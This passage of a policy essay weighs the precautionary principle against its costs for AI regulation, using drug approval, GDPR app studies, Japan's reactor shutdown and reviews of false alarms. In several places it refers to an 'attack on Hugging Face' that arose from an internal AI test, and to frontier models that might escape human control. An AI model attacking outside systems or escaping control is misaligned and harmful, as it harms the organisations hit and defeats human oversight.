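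In 2026 Insilico began a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually precedes approval, which it calls the first for a drug from generative AI. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) describes a 52-week study of 320 patients. The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in the article that Insilico's fastest projects have gone from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

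If the drug works, some patients who could have lived longer will die during those years. But this delay comes from the regulation of medicines and would exist without any AI law. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute uses drug approval as an example of precaution, because the developer has to show that a drug meets safety standards before selling it. There is good reason for that rule, since only 18 patients took the dose with the reported improvement, and a result from so few people can easily mislead.

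The example also shows that a benefit can be uncertain. Castro and McLaughlin's largest figures are forecasts too, such as $7 trillion from self-driving vehicles by 2050. Such a forecast is hardly more concrete than an expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by the same date. Benefits are most certain where people already use AI and least certain for models nobody has built. The argument from lost benefits is therefore strong against restrictions on proven medical systems, but much weaker against a delay in training the next frontier model.

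### Who can afford to comply

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 40% for one that earns $5 million. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to companies that already dominate it.

Economists have looked for such effects from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricted the use of personal data from May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven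 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a fall in new apps can include ones that many people would have used. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce consumers' gains from the app market by 32%. The estimate excludes privacy benefits that consumers don't notice or value.

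Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that many apps had disappeared because Google removed them. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it then carried out its first mass removal of outdated ones. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store shrank by only about 3% in the following quarter.

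This reply greatly weakens the claim about apps that left. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store as well. But that fall also began before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the market was slowing for other reasons. The GDPR applied to companies around the world, so it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison.

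The study also doesn't show that large companies gained at the expense of small ones. Castro and McLaughlin cite more direct evidence of this, a 30% fall in the market share of small online advertising firms that couldn't easily comply with the GDPR.

This evidence is most relevant to AI rules that cover many ordinary businesses, such as the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. It is less relevant to California's SB 53, because the law's revenue threshold protects start-ups, although the threshold might discourage companies from growing past it. A licence for frontier models could give established companies more protection if regulators relied on those companies' expertise and set standards that only they could meet.

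### Development that moves elsewhere

Castro and McLaughlin give several examples of places that fell behind because of strict rules. New York required companies to test self-driving cars under police supervision and to pay for the supervision, and they did very little testing there. Iceland's looser drone rules allowed thousands of deliveries, while most American drone operators needed special permission for each kind of flight that deliveries involve.

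These examples show that strict rules can hold back local industry. A rule meant to prevent AI catastrophes could do more harm if it moved projects to places with weaker safeguards, because a system that escaped control there would threaten other countries too.

Suppose a rule halves the risk from projects that stay where it applies, while projects that leave become twice as risky as before. If a share *s* of the projects leaves, the total risk is (1 − *s*) × 0.5 + *s* × 2 = 0.5 + 1.5*s* times its original level. The total risk therefore rises if more than a third of the projects leave. If moving doesn't make a project riskier than it was before the rule, the total risk can't rise.

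The number of projects that leave also depends on what the rule covers. The GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, so a developer with European users can't avoid it by moving. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are based. But a rule about sales does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in its laboratory abroad. Restrictions on development therefore need international agreement more than restrictions on products do.

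### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people learn how to be safe largely by trying things and correcting their errors. If a rule forbids all trials of a technology until someone proves that nothing will go wrong, people can't gain the experience they need to make it safer.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, applies similar reasoning to generative AI. Risk management assumes that people know the possible outcomes in advance, but nobody can know everything that will happen when millions of people use these systems. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

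This is a good argument when people can notice an error, survive it and correct it, as when a chatbot gives bad legal advice. It is much weaker for the irreversible harms discussed earlier.

Precaution can also help people learn. The rules for approving medicines give Insilico a strong reason to compare rentosertib with a placebo. If it had simply sold the drug, it would have seen more patients take it but known less about whether it worked. Similarly, California required a driver behind the wheel during tests of self-driving cars in 2014, then began to allow tests without one in 2018, after the technology had improved. Wildavsky's argument therefore works against a rule that forbids every trial, but it can support a staged release.

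### Deaths after Japan shut its reactors

A precaution can cause deaths if it takes away something people already rely on. After an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan stopped its other reactors over the following years. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths during cold weather in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, because people used less heating. They compared changes in electricity use and deaths across regions where prices rose by different amounts. The 21 cities had 28% of Japan's population, so if prices had the same effect elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600 (1,280 ÷ 0.28).

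The study compares its estimate of deaths from the shutdown with 1,232 deaths from the accident itself, of which officials attributed only one to radiation. Most of the others resulted from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. The study shows that a measure against a frightening danger can cause many deaths that nobody connects with it. It doesn't show that the shutdown was a mistake, because it doesn't estimate the chance that the shutdown prevented another accident. The government could also have saved some lives by helping people pay for heating.

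Delaying a new AI model differs from shutting down a power station because nobody depends on the new model yet. Switching off a model that hospitals already use, if a government had to do it, would be a much closer comparison. The Japanese case is therefore a good argument for acting before people depend on a system, and for keeping a substitute ready in case that system fails.

### Counting false alarms

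Critics also argue that precaution leads regulators to act against dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner found 88 alleged examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had imposed a measure and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used), that the suspected risk was absent.

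Only four cases met this standard, all of them American. In 1971 officials had farmers plant extra maize because they wrongly expected a crop disease to return, and in 1977 they required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. They were also reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The fourth case was a 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu after 12 soldiers fell ill and one died. About 40 million people received the vaccine and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came.

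One adviser had suggested storing the swine flu vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials feared that distributing it at that point would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, because vaccines had arrived too late in earlier epidemics, but waiting would have avoided the deaths.

In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most of the remaining alleged false alarms were warnings that regulators hadn't acted on, cases where critics had considered only one of several risks, or measures that could have created new dangers.

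The review is a good answer to anyone who cites a long list of supposed scares, but it doesn't show that precaution is cheap. It would not count a very expensive measure against a small but real danger as a false alarm. Nor would it count Japan's shutdown, because reactors do pose a risk.

The review's strict standard also excludes undecided cases. If all of these turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to about 33 of the 88. Mobile phones were one undecided case, and a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that they probably don't cause brain cancer. Researchers also can't easily list the products that precaution discouraged people from inventing.

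The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the cases in its *Late lessons* reports are early warnings that nobody acted on. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The cases show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right, because the editors didn't choose a random sample of all warnings.

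Andersen and Clubb point out in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that politicians often respond to warnings only after someone has estimated the cost of inaction. This makes it easy to neglect dangers that are hard to price, including the worst long-term risks of AI.

Hansen and Tickner's standard is also difficult to apply to those risks. If a government blocks a model because it might escape human control, researchers may never be highly confident that the model would have been safe. The restriction would then remain an undecided case, however much it cost. A government can't rely on later events to show whether such a measure was worthwhile, which is another reason to set a budget and a review date in advance.

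### What critics would do instead

Critics of precaution favour different policies, and some of them leave considerable room for protective action.

| Policy | Approach to ordinary uses of AI | Approach to a catastrophic threat |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | Permit them and fix problems later | Act early only if there is a compelling case that serious harm will occur |
| Proactionary principle | Count the benefits that a restriction would give up | Keep measures in proportion to the size and probability of harm |
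| EU innovation principle | Design rules that help innovation where possible | Leave room for strict rules, but consider their effect on innovation |
| Rules for specific uses | Regulate each use and compensate victims | Rely mainly on rules for that use and arrangements for repairing harm |
| Resilience | Permit most uses and strengthen society's defences | Improve defences and reduce uncertainty, but avoid drastic restrictions |

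The policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised *permissionless innovation*. An article in Communications of the ACM recommends it for most AI and warns that precaution could deprive people of life-saving benefits. A Mercatus Center paper also presents the choice as one between early limits and experimentation. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) accepts that hybrids exist but argues that the crucial question is which legal default applies at the start.

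This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, so the approach depends heavily on what counts as a compelling case. Permissionless innovation could allow strict rules for AI agents if the attack on Hugging Face counts, but it offers no protection against a first catastrophe if nothing less than a catastrophe counts.

The philosopher Max More's *proactionary principle* emphasises people's freedom to innovate. More wants regulators to rely on the available science instead of popular fears, and to count both the direct burdens of a restriction and the opportunities lost because of it. Defenders of precaution could accept much of this, since he also wants regulators to consider how large a harm might be. But it is hard to keep a protective measure in proportion to the probability of harm when nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability.

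The EU's innovation principle is compatible with precaution in practice. The European Commission said in 2018 that it would apply the innovation principle to new AI rules, and the EU later adopted the AI Act, which includes duties to reduce systemic risks. Castro and McLaughlin's report contains a stronger version of the principle, which allows regulation only when market forces, existing law and lawsuits are unlikely to be enough and the potential harm is more than minor.

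Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. They reject it for AI largely because they considered warnings of an AI catastrophe "nonsense". Their disagreement with defenders of precaution is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is, and the evidence on that has changed since 2019. The attack on Hugging Face in particular makes it hard to dismiss those warnings so confidently.

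Howell recommends rules for particular uses and ways to compensate victims, possibly through insurance. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, also wants governments to regulate applications in each sector, mainly through existing law. He argues that treating AI as a single technology is a mistake. Regulating by application suits problems such as a biased hiring system or a faulty medical device, but rules for hospitals would not have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

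Insurance is also difficult when failures coincide. If the thousand institutions in the earlier example all used one model, an insurer would need enough money to compensate a million people at once. Insurance could not cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk. They support early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI, and they want governments to reduce uncertainty through research and greater transparency. They argue that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

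Much of this is compatible with precaution, but the two approaches conflict over models with published weights. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to AI, partly to promote competition and help defenders, but accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that is unsure who is right could adopt the measures both sides support and delay only the publication of the most dangerous models' weights, since it couldn't reverse publication.

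### Replies from defenders of precaution

Defenders can reply that narrow rules for frontier models would not affect most uses of AI. Most of the policies that Castro and McLaughlin criticise concern particular uses, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. A regulator could examine a new frontier model while Insilico continued to design drugs and hospitals continued to use Deep Patient.

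This reply is largely right about uses that don't depend on the new model. But delaying a frontier model also delays the products companies would build on it, so a rule that covers only a few developers can still affect many users.

While a new model is delayed, users can keep using the older one. Suppose the old model produces benefits worth 100 a year, and the new one would increase this to 130. A three-month delay then means losing benefits worth 7.5, while withdrawing the old model for three months would mean losing 25. The loss from the delay would be larger if the new model could do something important that the old one couldn't, such as find a cure for a disease.

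Defenders can also argue that a disaster would itself hold back progress. Japan's nuclear shutdown supports this argument, because the Fukushima accident led to the restrictions that made electricity more expensive. Better protection against the tsunami might have prevented both the accident and the later deaths from cold.

Suppose an AI safety rule delays progress by three months, and a serious accident would delay it by ten years. The rule would save time on average if it reduced the chance of such an accident by more than 2.5 percentage points (0.25 ÷ 10). The required reduction would be smaller if we also counted the harm to the accident's victims.

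But an accident won't necessarily stop a technology. Hansen and Tickner report that the US nuclear industry was already in serious trouble before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the end of nuclear construction in the country. By late 1975, companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. Construction had become expensive to finance, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. The attack on Hugging Face didn't stop AI development either, since OpenAI later released a more capable model.

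A disaster that killed many people might lead to much stricter rules, especially if governments had prepared no other response. If officials had tested how to shut down one AI system while keeping hospitals running, they could stop only the faulty system. Without that preparation, they might shut down many safe systems too.
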